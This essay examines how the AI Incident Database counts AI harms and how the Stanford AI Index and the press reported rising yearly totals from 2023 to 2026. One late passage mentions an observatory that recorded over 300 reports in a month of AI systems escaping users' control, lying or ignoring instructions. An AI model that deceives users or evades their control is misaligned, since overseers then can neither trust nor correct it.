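# AI Incident Database counts in the Stanford AI Index, and what Sean McGregor says a rising count shows

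## How the AI Incident Database produces a yearly count

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Anyone can submit a case, usually as a news article, and human editors decide which cases to include. The AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, publishes the number of incidents in the database for the previous year (233 for 2024, 362 for 2025). Newspapers cite those totals as evidence that AI incidents are rising sharply. How strongly the totals support that claim depends on how the editors count incidents.

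### From a spreadsheet to a public archive

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, founded the database and is now the Collaborative's executive director. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) traced the project back to "a humble spreadsheet" in 2018. The project settled on the word "incidents" after considering alternatives. "Accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, such as a deepfake scam, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" is too narrow. "Incidents" covers everything, so a yearly total includes malfunctions, deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems.

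The database went public in 2020 with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a cooperative of companies and non-profits. McGregor (2020) used aviation as the model in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. The aviation industry records its failures and uses them to make flying safer, whereas McGregor argued that companies deploying AI kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no "collective memory of their failings". The archive then held just over 1,000 news articles and other documents. Preventing repeated failures requires good examples of each kind of failure but not a complete set, and nobody designed the archive to measure how often failures occur.

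### One incident, from article to total

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert software, which scans the school's camera footage for guns, flagged the student's empty Doritos bag as a possible gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student, and found the bag. ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025) reports that the district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal had not realised this and told the school's police officer, who called for support.

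In the database, the ABC7 article is a *report*, meaning one source document with its own title, author and date. The event it describes is the *incident*. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the second version of the editors' rulebook, defines an incident as an event that implicates an AI system and allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The submitter fills in a form with the article's text, web address and publication date, proposes a date for the event, and leaves the incident number blank if the event looks new. An editor then searches for an existing record and decides whether the event qualifies as an incident.

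That decision depends largely on whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. At Kenwood it fairly clearly would not have, since the alert set off the police response. People then mishandled a cancelled alert, but that does not matter, because the system need not be the only cause or even the main one. Omnilert's statement to CNN that the process had "functioned as intended" does not matter either. The editor also needs a specific event and a harm that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage does not meet the harm requirement, however many users complain, unless it leads to something worse.

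The AI Incident Database also counts near harm, in which an AI system starts a harmful chain of events but something outside the system stops it. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked. In January 2025, fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as two top executives of DNB Bank in a live video meeting and told staff in Singapore to transfer millions of dollars. The bank recognised the fraud and lost nothing. The database still lists the attempt as *Incident 1246* (2025), which adds one to the 2025 total, the same as an incident in which someone died.

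CBS News and the Guardian also covered the Kenwood case, but the AI Incident Database groups all three reports under one record, *Incident 1250*. A later lawsuit or official finding would be added to the same record. This is why the database holds so many more reports than incidents. On 13 October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which McGregor co-wrote. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites figures of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports by March 2026. An incident has about four reports on average, but the number varies widely. A 2016 case in which a security robot rolled over a child in a mall has 27, while many incidents have only one.

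The yearly totals count only incidents, so additional articles about the same event don't change the total, provided the editors match them correctly. Matching takes enough work that *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to suggest the links. The 6,173 in the title of McGregor's talk is the number of reports, which is roughly four times the number of incidents.

The editor also writes a title and a short description. The database's governing principle is to record publicly documented allegations, and in Atherton and McGregor's words it "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". So the Kenwood title begins "Alleged False Positive", although the search, the bag and the company's regret are hardly in dispute. A yearly total is therefore a count of allegations that an editor found adequately sourced. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved,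 the editors can reclassify or remove the record.

The incident date determines the year in which an incident is counted. Editors use the day the harmful event occurred. For an ongoing episode they use the date of the first known harm, and for a bounded series of acts the date of the earliest identifiable one. If none of those is available, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of the harm, and finally the publication date of the article that established the record. The Kenwood incident had a clear date, 20 October 2025, so it adds one to the 2025 count. In the DNB case, the editor's note gives 3 February, the day an article appeared, as the incident date, while the date field has 21 January, when the attempt reportedly began. Both dates fall in 2025, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the yearly count, but one that spanned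 New Year would change the year in which the incident is counted.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* says that AI incidents are typically dated by when they were reported, which is days to months after the event. This is hard to reconcile with the editors' rule. The individual records seem to use the event date when the sources give one and the reporting date when they don't.

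### Why the totals for past years change

The database dates an incident by when it happened, not when an editor entered it, so a case entered late is counted in an earlier year. In August 2023, police in Fairview, Tennessee, arrested a 13-year-old after Gaggle, a system that monitors pupils' messages, flagged what was reportedly a joke. Reporting on the arrest seems to have begun on 8 August 2025. Two days later, an editor created the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1167* (2025) and dated it 15 August 2023, marking the day as approximate. The new entry raised the 2023 total by one, two years after the arrest.

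Incidents can also enter the database years after they become public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1222* (2025) concerns Hello Digit, a savings app whose algorithm allegedly pushed customers into overdraft. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published its action against the company on 10 August 2022, but the case did not enter the database until 4 October 2025. The database also uses the notice's date as the incident date, though the overdrafts must have happened earlier.

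Both cases belong to a batch that Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, set out in full: the 101 incidents, numbers 1153 to 1253, that the database added from August to October 2025. Daniel Atherton is its lead editor. Sorted by the date of the event, the batch looks like this:

| Date of incident | Records added August–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 48 |
| January–July 2025 | 41 |
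| 2024 | 7 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 |

Fewer than half of the new records concern events from those three months, and twelve of them changed the total for a year that was already over. Each year therefore has a first-published count, which the AI Index prints, and a revised count, which usually rises over time. Growth measured from an older year's revised count to the latest year's first-published count will tend to look smaller than it later turns out to be, because the older year has had more time to accumulate records.

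### What can move the total with no change in the world

Staffing is the clearest influence on the count. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. Its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined and 93 from the next named person. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Isaak Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues give a total of 1,460 incidents in the database at about the same time. Around six in ten therefore came from Atherton, so hiring or losing an editor would noticeably change the total.

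Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 and attributed the drop to limits in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Such a dip also makes the following year's count look higher by comparison. Intake has been steady more recently, with 101 records from August to October 2025 and 108 in the following three months, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. These figures could reflect a steady rate of incidents or a limit of about a hundred records that the editors can process in a quarter.

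The count also depends on how editors treat repeated events. The database defines a *variant* as a separate event with the same AI system, much the same causes and much the same harm as a known incident. According to its website, variants are listed under the first reported incident rather than separately. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's software raised another false gun alarm at another Baltimore County school, Parkville High. Police searched the building and staff moved students to a supervised area. This looks like a clear variant, but the database lists it separately as *Incident 1267*. That choice is defensible, since nobody at Parkville was handcuffed, and Atherton and McGregor allow a new incident where grouping would obscure a distinct location or response. But a stricter editor would have made the 2025 total one lower, and the same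 discretion applies to many possible records when systems fail in the same way week after week.

Campaigns raise the same problem on a larger scale. Under the October 2026 guide, editors may create separate records for a broad operation and a single event within it, if the event is independently documented and useful to look up. Editors were already doing this before the guide was written. "Quantum AI", an investment fraud with fake celebrity endorsements, is incident 1236, dated 1 January 2020. A deepfake of the Irish presidential candidate Heather Humphreys, which Atherton places in the same group of scams, is incident 1207, dated September 2025. The same group of scams therefore adds to the counts for both 2020 and 2025. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against creating a record for every post or target just to increase the number of records. Editors still have to judge where to stop.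 In the 2025 roundup, Atherton says they sometimes have to choose between logging another deepfake advertisement and waiting until there are enough to call a cluster.

### Which events get in at all

The database relies on press coverage, court filings and other public disclosures, so it misses events that nobody writes about publicly. Chen and colleagues, business students at George Washington University who published their coursework on the AIID's blog, studied how this affects the collection. They converted the text of reports from 1996 to 2024 into numerical form and grouped the reports by subject. Substantial coverage began around 2015, with robots and self-driving cars prominent. Stories about robots then became less common, while attention moved to topics such as predictive policing and, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI. These shifts partly reflect wider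 use of the technology and partly reflect journalists' changing interests, and the students concluded that nobody can extrapolate the total number of AI incidents from the database.

Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harm that happens inside private organisations or through routine administration.

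Even well-reported harm may be hard to divide into separate incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents for cases that had strained their own methods. Their best example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, so the starting date is uncertain. The scandal could also be counted as a single incident or as one for every family, and the database counts it as one. The database also has one record for a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because reports of such crashes often lack the detail to tell them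 apart.

Harm spread thinly over a population is even harder to record. Paeth and colleagues discuss YouTube, which allegedly recommended election-fraud content to the viewers most inclined to believe it. Individual victims are hard to name, and the editors recorded it as an incident against society at large. Paeth and colleagues also point out that a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of people even if it rarely errs, and few of those errors will make the news.

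As a result, the events counted as single incidents vary widely in scale. The August to October 2025 batch includes one incident in which Google's AI summaries reportedly got a Missouri restaurant's pizza specials wrong, and another in which McDonald's hiring platform reportedly exposed the data of 64 million job applicants.

Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues argue that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for the level of harm in a given year. A lower bound is less useful for measuring the trend, because it also rises when journalists write more about AI or when editors clear a backlog.

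## 2023 to 2025: forecasts, the AI Index and press reports of a sharp rise

### McGregor's forecast for 2023

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, McGregor told Newsweek that "we expect AI incidents to far more than double in 2023". The team was also preparing for incidents to follow some version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *AI Accidents Are Set to Skyrocket This Year* (2023) reported that the AI Incident Database had 90 incidents for 2022 and 45 for the first three months of 2023. At that rate, the 2023 total would be 180, double that of 2022. Newsweek pointed out that this assumed constant use of AI, when use was clearly growing, so McGregor expected a total well above 180.

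In December 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported that the number of incidents in the database had more than doubled that year, to slightly over 400. With generative models coming into use, the database's editors expected the curve to "soon become vertical". That curve shows the size of the whole archive, which grows whenever an editor adds a record, however old the incident. Editors must have added more than 200 records in 2022, but only about 90 incidents date from that year, so more than half of the growth came from adding older incidents. The number of incidents occurring each year rose much more slowly. Fox News (2023), which reported the forecast, gave 37 for 2019, 78 for 2020 and 90 for 2022. The archive's curve did not become vertical afterwards either. It reached 1,200 incidents in October 2025, an average of fewer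 than 300 new records a year since the forecast.

The forecast of "far more than double" was wrong. Doubling Newsweek's 90 would have taken 180 incidents in 2023, and both the early and revised counts are lower. Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) gives 121, from data that the VPN company downloaded on 16 January 2024. The AI Index printed 123 that April, 37% more than Newsweek's figure. Editors have since added more cases from 2023, and the 2025 AI Index implies a revised count of about 149, 66% more than Newsweek's figure.

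The straight-line projection failed because the first quarter was unusual. Surfshark's quarterly figures for 2023 are 54, 33, 14 and 22 (which add up to 123, not 121). ChatGPT was new, and OpenAI was involved in over a quarter of the year's incidents. Surfshark suggested that companies had begun to take preventive measures. Another possible explanation is that editors had not yet entered many of the autumn's cases by mid-January, but this can't explain the whole drop. Even if all of the roughly 26 incidents added over the following year came from the second half of 2023, that half would have 62 incidents, against 87 in the first. The slowdown in recorded incidents was probably real, but journalists losing interest in chatbot mishaps would have produced the same pattern.

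McGregor's remark about Moore's law was in effect another, slower forecast, and it was more accurate. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, which would take 90 incidents in 2022 to 127 in 2023 and 180 in 2024. The first-published counts were 123 and 233, so the forecast was close for 2023 and too low for 2024.

The miss also shouldn't count too strongly against McGregor, because the December 2022 post introduced the "variant", a rule for grouping repeats of a known incident, to cope with the accelerating pace. If thousands of people had suffered the same chatbot failure, the database would have grouped most of those cases under an existing record, leaving the total unchanged. The forecast was wrong about that total, but this is weak evidence about how often AI caused harm in 2023.

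McGregor also told Newsweek that it was impossible to say whether AI had become safer or more dangerous per use. Aviation is safer than ever per mile flown, he said, but nobody has a good measure of the "distance" that AI travels, because "we only observe the failures and not the successes". Fox News repeated the forecast and the figures of 90, 45 and 180, but left out this caveat. It did quote McGregor's hope that the database would dispel the idea that ChatGPT and similar systems were "god machines" going rogue.

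### Three editions of the AI Index

The 2023 edition of the AI Index came out in the same month as the Newsweek article and also described a steep rise, but it used a different database. Ngo (2023), in *Technical AI Ethics*, took the numbers from the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent public collection that began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The repository had 260 entries for 2021, 26 times as many as for 2012. There were therefore only ten entries for 2012, all added retrospectively because the repository did not yet exist. With a 2012 count this small, ten more entries for that year would have cut the growth factor from 26 to 13.

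Ngo's main finding was that "the number of incidents concerning the misuse of AI is rapidly rising", and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* listed it fifth among its top ten takeaways. Ngo attributed the rise to greater use of AI and greater awareness of misuse, and warned that older incidents may be underreported because tracking had since improved. The chart stopped at 2021 because vetting incidents for the repository takes a long time. IEEE Spectrum reported that misuse incidents were "shooting up" but noted that the data ran about a year behind.

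The AIAAIC total also includes controversies. For example, critics objected that Intel's work on software to read students' emotions over Zoom might lead to harm. The AI Incident Database doesn't count such cases as incidents. McGregor and colleagues call them "issues", meaning alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

The 2024 edition switched to the AI Incident Database. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, gave 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% on 2022 and more than twentyfold since 2013, under the heading "The number of AI incidents continues to rise". The section on incidents mentions AIAAIC only in a footnote, as another database. A reader comparing the two editions would find 260 incidents for 2021 and 123 for 2023, and could easily conclude that incidents had halved.

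Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also mixes the two sources. It charts the AI Incident Database's series under a title that uses AIAAIC's phrase. The examples beneath the chart, a deepfake of President Zelenskyy surrendering and AI monitoring of calls from US prisons, are ones that Ngo took from AIAAIC.

Reuel described the database as tracking "ethical misuse" and gave self-driving cars that kill pedestrians as the first example, though such a crash is normally a malfunction rather than misuse. Alongside the 2023 total, Reuel cited sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift as a notable example, but these date from January 2024 and so belong in the following year's count. Reuel gave much the same caveats as Ngo: wider use, more awareness and better tracking, so earlier incidents may have been underreported.

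In the 2025 edition's *Responsible AI*, Reuel (2025) gave 233 incidents for 2024, "a record high" and an increase of 56.4%. The heading, "The number of AI incident reports continues to increase", used the wrong unit, because the database distinguishes incidents from reports and the 233 are incidents. Reuel gave fuller caveats this time, noting that the database depends on media reports and so misses many incidents, and that greater familiarity with AI may be leading people to report incidents more often. Reuel added in a footnote that the totals for earlier years keep changing.

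Stanford also published a short summary of the 2025 edition in ten charts. Under the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI", Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) said that the count "isn't comprehensive" but that it showed "a staggering increase in issues". The summary left out a more important caveat, Reuel's point about more frequent reporting. An incomplete count can still track a trend if it misses about the same share of incidents every year, but more frequent reporting is a reason to doubt that it does.

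### Reworking the growth rate

The changing totals described in Reuel's footnote greatly affect the 56.4% figure. If 233 is 56.4% more than the 2023 total, the 2023 total must be 233 / 1.564, or about 149. The previous edition printed 123, and editors had since added about 26 incidents to 2023. The 56.4% therefore compares a revised count for 2023 with a first-published count for 2024. Comparing the two first-published counts gives a rise of about 89% (233 / 123 ≈ 1.89).

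| Year of incident | First-published count (AI Index) | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None, as the 2023 edition used AIAAIC (Newsweek printed 90 in April 2023) | 93, implied by the 2024 edition; about 100 on the 2025 edition's chart |
| 2023 | 123 | 149, implied by the 2025 edition |
| 2024 | 233 | 253 in April 2025; 265 in July 2025 |

The 89% is the fairer figure if the AI Index took both counts at about the same time of year and the editors worked at about the same speed. The timing seems to match fairly well. The count of 123 is close to what Surfshark found in mid-January 2024, and the count of 233 also looks early, because higher totals for 2024 appeared within weeks of publication. It is harder to know whether the editors worked at the same speed, and if they processed the 2024 cases faster, 89% is too high.

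The 2024 total kept rising. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), published on 2 July, put it at 265, which is 78% above the 149 for 2023 (somewhat less if the 2023 total had grown further by then). The 2026 edition of the AI Index still gives 233 for 2024. The growth rate for 2023 also rose, from 32.3% in the 2024 edition to about 50% on the 2025 edition's chart. The 50% figure relies on Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (2025), which read the chart as roughly 150 incidents for 2023 and 100 for 2022.

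So the growth rates in the AI Index probably understated how fast the database grew, though they may still have overstated how fast harm grew if journalists and submitters were recording a larger share of incidents.

### "Harmful incidents" in the press

Tom's Hardware's headline changed Reuel's "reported AI incidents" to "harmful incidents", which dropped the reminder that these are published allegations and left out near harm. The article itself restored "reported", but its wording, "233 harmful or dangerous incidents were reported to the AIID", made the database sound like a place where people file complaints. One reader commented that if only 233 people had been offended enough to file a report in a whole year, AI must have a better safety record than any other technology. Neither the journalist's alarm nor the reader's reassurance was well founded.

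In *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, an infographic for the Kenyan newspaper The Star, Wanyoike (2025) defined incidents as harms or near-harms "caused by AI", a stricter test than the database applies. Wanyoike still kept the word "reported" in the title, and took the "dramatic rise" to 233 incidents as a sign of growing challenges for the safe and ethical use of AI.

On 22 April 2025, two weeks after the AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024, the Independent reported "a record 253" for the same year (Cuthbertson, 2025, *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be taken seriously*). The article also cites the Stanford report, but attributes the 253 to the database. Both numbers can be right, since 253 falls between the AI Index's 233 and the 265 that The National gave in July.

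McGregor told the Independent that the sharp rise was no surprise. He compared the moment to five years after the first aeroplane, except that everyone already has a plane before anyone has worked out how to make it reliable. He said that AI systems "are getting safer each year for people to use", but that people are also putting them to new uses and malicious actors are learning to exploit them. On this account, the count can rise even while each system improves. Mario Herger, a technology trend researcher whom Cuthbertson also interviewed, said that AI is generally getting safer and that incidents are surging because more people use it.

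This explanation is plausible, but it goes further than McGregor did in 2023. Back then, nobody could say that AI was 30% safer than the year before, because nobody measured how much people used it. The Independent article gives no new measurement of use, and the incident count can't provide one. The explanation also leaves out changes in news coverage. Atherton later told TIME that the rise partly reflected greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

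There is some evidence for both halves of McGregor's explanation. Stanford's ten-chart summary cites a survey in which 71% of organisations said they used generative AI somewhere in their business in 2024, up from 33% a year earlier. Recorded incidents rose more slowly, by between 56% and 89%. If the amount of use grew as fast as the number of organisations using it, there were fewer recorded incidents per use in 2024 than in 2023. That is a big assumption, and a survey of organisations doesn't cover the scammers and classmates who make deepfakes. According to The National, deepfakes have accounted for almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023, which fits McGregor's point about malicious actors.

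## 2026: the total of 362 and how the press used the database

The 2026 AI Index, published in April, puts the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 at 362, up from 233 for 2024. Its chapter on responsible AI lists both figures among its highlights and describes the increase as significant. The chapter also explains the data more fully than earlier editions did.

According to the chapter, review by human editors improves the records but slows additions, and coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents, so the database may miss more incidents in less accessible regions. The AI Index keeps the database as its main source because of its "reliability and stable incident records", according to a footnote. The next footnote repeats the previous edition's warning that totals for past years keep changing. Both can be true, since an individual record usually changes little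 while the number of records for a year grows. But the word "stable" could give readers too much confidence in the yearly totals.

Many readers will have seen the figures without these warnings. Stanford's web page for the chapter repeats 362 and 233 but omits the caveats. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* also gives both numbers and says the increase reflects "a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings". That may be right, but the incident count doesn't measure how widely AI is used. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) keeps the caveats that the database probably undercounts incidents and that editors revise the data for past years.

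### The OECD monitor

The AI Index also reports figures from the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that rate it would collect about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. The AI Index concludes that both trackers show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

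Agreement between two sources is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong in different ways, and the AI Incident Database and the monitor mostly couldn't. Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues point out that both aggregate news reports about separate incidents. If newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to AI, both counts would rise even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Both would also rise if more people used AI and each use was exactly as risky as before. The agreement does make extra work by the database's editors a less likely explanation, because the monitor doesn't rely on them and its count rose too.

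The OECD says on the monitor's web page that AI incidents have had more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. One would expect this if part of the rise comes from journalists covering AI more, although a large increase in product announcements would also lower the share. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* takes a similar approach, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of coverage changes.

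### How large the rise was

The count rose 55%, from 233 to 362. This isn't directly comparable with the previous edition's 56.4%, which used a revised count for the earlier year. The 2026 edition kept the first-published 233 for 2024, although the database had since shown 253 and then, in July 2025, the 265 that The National reported. With first-published counts throughout, growth slowed from 89% to 55%.

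The 2024 total had grown further by the time the AI Index appeared. Atherton's quarterly roundups list 14 incidents from 2024 that the database added between August 2025 and January 2026. Unless the editors removed or redated other records, the revised count for 2024 was then at least 279. Measured from that count, the rise is at most 30%. The same method gave 56.4% a year earlier.

But 30% underestimates the database's growth, because the 2025 total was also incomplete. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, according to the business site TechRound, compared with the AI Index's 362. In the roundup for May to July 2026, Atherton lists incidents 1471 to 1592. Of these, 37 date from 2025, which brings that year's total to at least 399.

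| Count for 2025 | Count for 2024 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 362 (first published) | 233 (first published) | 55% |
| 362 (first published) | 253 (April 2025) | 43% |
| 362 (first published) | 265 (July 2025) | 37% |
| 362 (first published) | At least 279 (January 2026) | At most 30% |
| At least 399 (July 2026) | 265 (July 2025) | At least 51% |

The first and last rows are the fairest comparisons because they compare totals that had accumulated for about the same time. They agree fairly well, so the number of recorded incidents probably grew by about half.

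A change in the editors' work could still have inflated that figure. In February 2025 Atherton wrote that the team had processed much of its initial backlog by about November 2024 and could now keep up more easily with new incidents. The editors were therefore more likely to enter incidents from 2025 quickly than those from 2024. The effect on the growth rate seems small, since the 2024 total grew by 14% between its first publication and the following July, and the 2025 total grew by at least 10%.

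The totals also depend on where Atherton searches. From February to April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news for incidents that the database had missed. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election then led Atherton to work backwards through local coverage. Six of the 37 late additions for 2025 are from Kosovo. These searches correct some of the bias towards English-language news, but they also raise the totals whether or not harm has increased. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred in a country or involved a particular company. The database took in 148 new incidents from May to July, up from 109 in the previous three months, so the earlier pace of about a hundred a quarter was not a fixed limit.

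### A business survey

The same chapter of the AI Index includes survey figures that don't depend on journalists. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, though not China, in 2024 and 2025. In both years, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which the AI Index presents as an increase in the number of incidents.

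It isn't clear that the number increased. The share with one or two incidents fell from 42% to 29%, but the share with ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%. If one takes the middle of each range and counts "ten or more" as twelve, the average is a little over four incidents per affected organisation in both years. In the 2025 survey, 25% of respondents said that their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents, up from 17%.

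So the survey shows little sign of a rise in a year when the database's count grew by about half. The two results are compatible because they cover different harms. A company would rarely know about a scam that uses a celebrity deepfake to defraud a pensioner, and such scams are a large part of the database. The 8% is also a small group, so a few unusual answers could shift its percentages. But if the surveyed companies used more AI in 2025 than in 2024, a flat incident rate would suggest less harm per use inside those companies.

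### What the editors say the count is for

On 19 January 2026, TIME reported that incidents in the database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton attributed part of the rise to media scrutiny, and told the magazine that news was still one of the best public sources on AI harm but missed a great deal. Journalists cover only some incidents, people submit only some of those to the database, and all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". If Atherton is right on both points, AI harm is much more common than the database count indicates but is growing more slowly.

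The article also gives an example of how much a single record can cover. By one estimate, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Atherton's list has one record for the images that Grok generated in replies on X, Incident 1329, dated 25 December.

Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, and colleagues used a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of harm. They found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The researchers had not fully validated the tool, but its results were consistent with those of Cybernews, which sorted the 2025 entries and found that deepfakes accounted for 179 of 346 incidents.

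The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What experts can learn by tracking AI harms* (2026), which featured McGregor's work, described the database more modestly, as "not an archive of all of AI's problems". According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where McGregor is a fellow, the database is valuable because it captures "emerging risks and especially significant issues in AI adoption". This is close to McGregor's original aim of helping companies avoid one another's mistakes. For that purpose, the first deepfake of a finance minister is more useful than the fiftieth. The Bulletin nevertheless illustrated its newsletter with a graph of rising incident numbers. The data ended in December 2024, so the graph showed 2024 as the highest year so far on the same day that TIME reported 2025 had overtaken it.

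Some researchers outside the project make the same distinction. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a paper about the mismatch between deepfake detectors and actual deepfake harm, uses the database to verify particular cases, such as the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup. It calls the database "not useful as a volumetric measure", because its contents depend on what the editors select rather than on how often harm happens.

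### How a blog post became a study

On 2 February 2026, Atherton published the roundup for November to January on the database's blog. The first section was headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Atherton described impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive thread among the 108 new incidents, and listed cases involving Thai news presenters, Greece's finance minister and a long series of Elon Musk impersonations. Atherton called this part of "an industrial fraud stack", but did not estimate how common such fraud was or compare it with an earlier period.

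Four days later the Guardian published an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The same day, in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, Nawrocki (2026) wrote on a payments industry site that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" in three months. This was wrong, because the 108 records covered incidents of every kind, including a Waymo car that reportedly killed a cat, a false earthquake alert and a clarinet that a school's security system mistook for a gun. On 9 February, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also called the post a study.

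McGregor and seven co-authors discussed the episode that April in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They were uneasy that "an informal blog post" had been treated as a study. They took this as a sign that the public wants such declarations and that there is a responsibility to make them correctly. The paper proposes that panels of experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established, using the incident data as one input. It then tries this approach on deepfake fraud.

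Atherton's claim may well have been true. A long list of similar scams from many countries is reasonable evidence that fraudsters are repeating a method that works. The list is much weaker evidence of scale, since editors who look for deepfake scams will find more of them. In May, Atherton mentioned the Guardian article and said, more carefully, that deepfake scams were prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends".

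*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), published on 23 June, was much less cautious than the April paper. McGregor wrote that the database had become "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". The first example of the project's achievements, given in the next sentence, was the Guardian's use of "our analysis" to report industrial-scale deepfake fraud.

This is hard to reconcile with the April paper, which says that incident databases can't measure risk without further data on how widely people use AI systems and how often they report incidents. McGregor may have meant "measure" loosely, as the reference that everyone consults, and a post that ends with an appeal for donations will naturally emphasize achievements. But a journalist who read only the June post would have good reason to treat the yearly total as a measurement. The April paper is the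 better guide to what the count can show, since it gives its reasons.

Most of the June post is about why better data doesn't exist. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident records, but eight years later they mostly hadn't. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written record of harm can become evidence against them in court. Governments find it easier to collect security flaws than harms, because a public list of harms increases the legal exposure of powerful firms. McGregor advised governments to start with AI security incidents and then broaden. He pointed to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress that June, as a possible route to federal incident reporting. Until reporting of this kind exists, the database has to rely on the news, with the problems Atherton described to TIME.

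### Since July 2026

Researchers have continued to use these databases to study trends. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository to study 1,331 incidents involving children. It found that recorded incidents were low and flat until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated after 2022. It acknowledges reporting bias in all three sources. Combining them improves coverage but doesn't remove a bias they share. The paper describes the rise in malicious use as consistent with the "growing visibility" of such incidents.

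Some of the most dramatic headlines now come from counts other than the AI Incident Database's. On 29 August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The observatory tracks reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. Its July total was not far below the first published AI Incident Database count for all of 2025.

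A month later, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) gave a figure orders of magnitude larger still. At about the same time, incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's home page had reached only 1697 after eight years of collecting. The gap mostly reflects different definitions of an incident, since a company searching its own systems can count events that harmed no one and were never reported in the news.

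## 2026: tests of whether incident counts track risk

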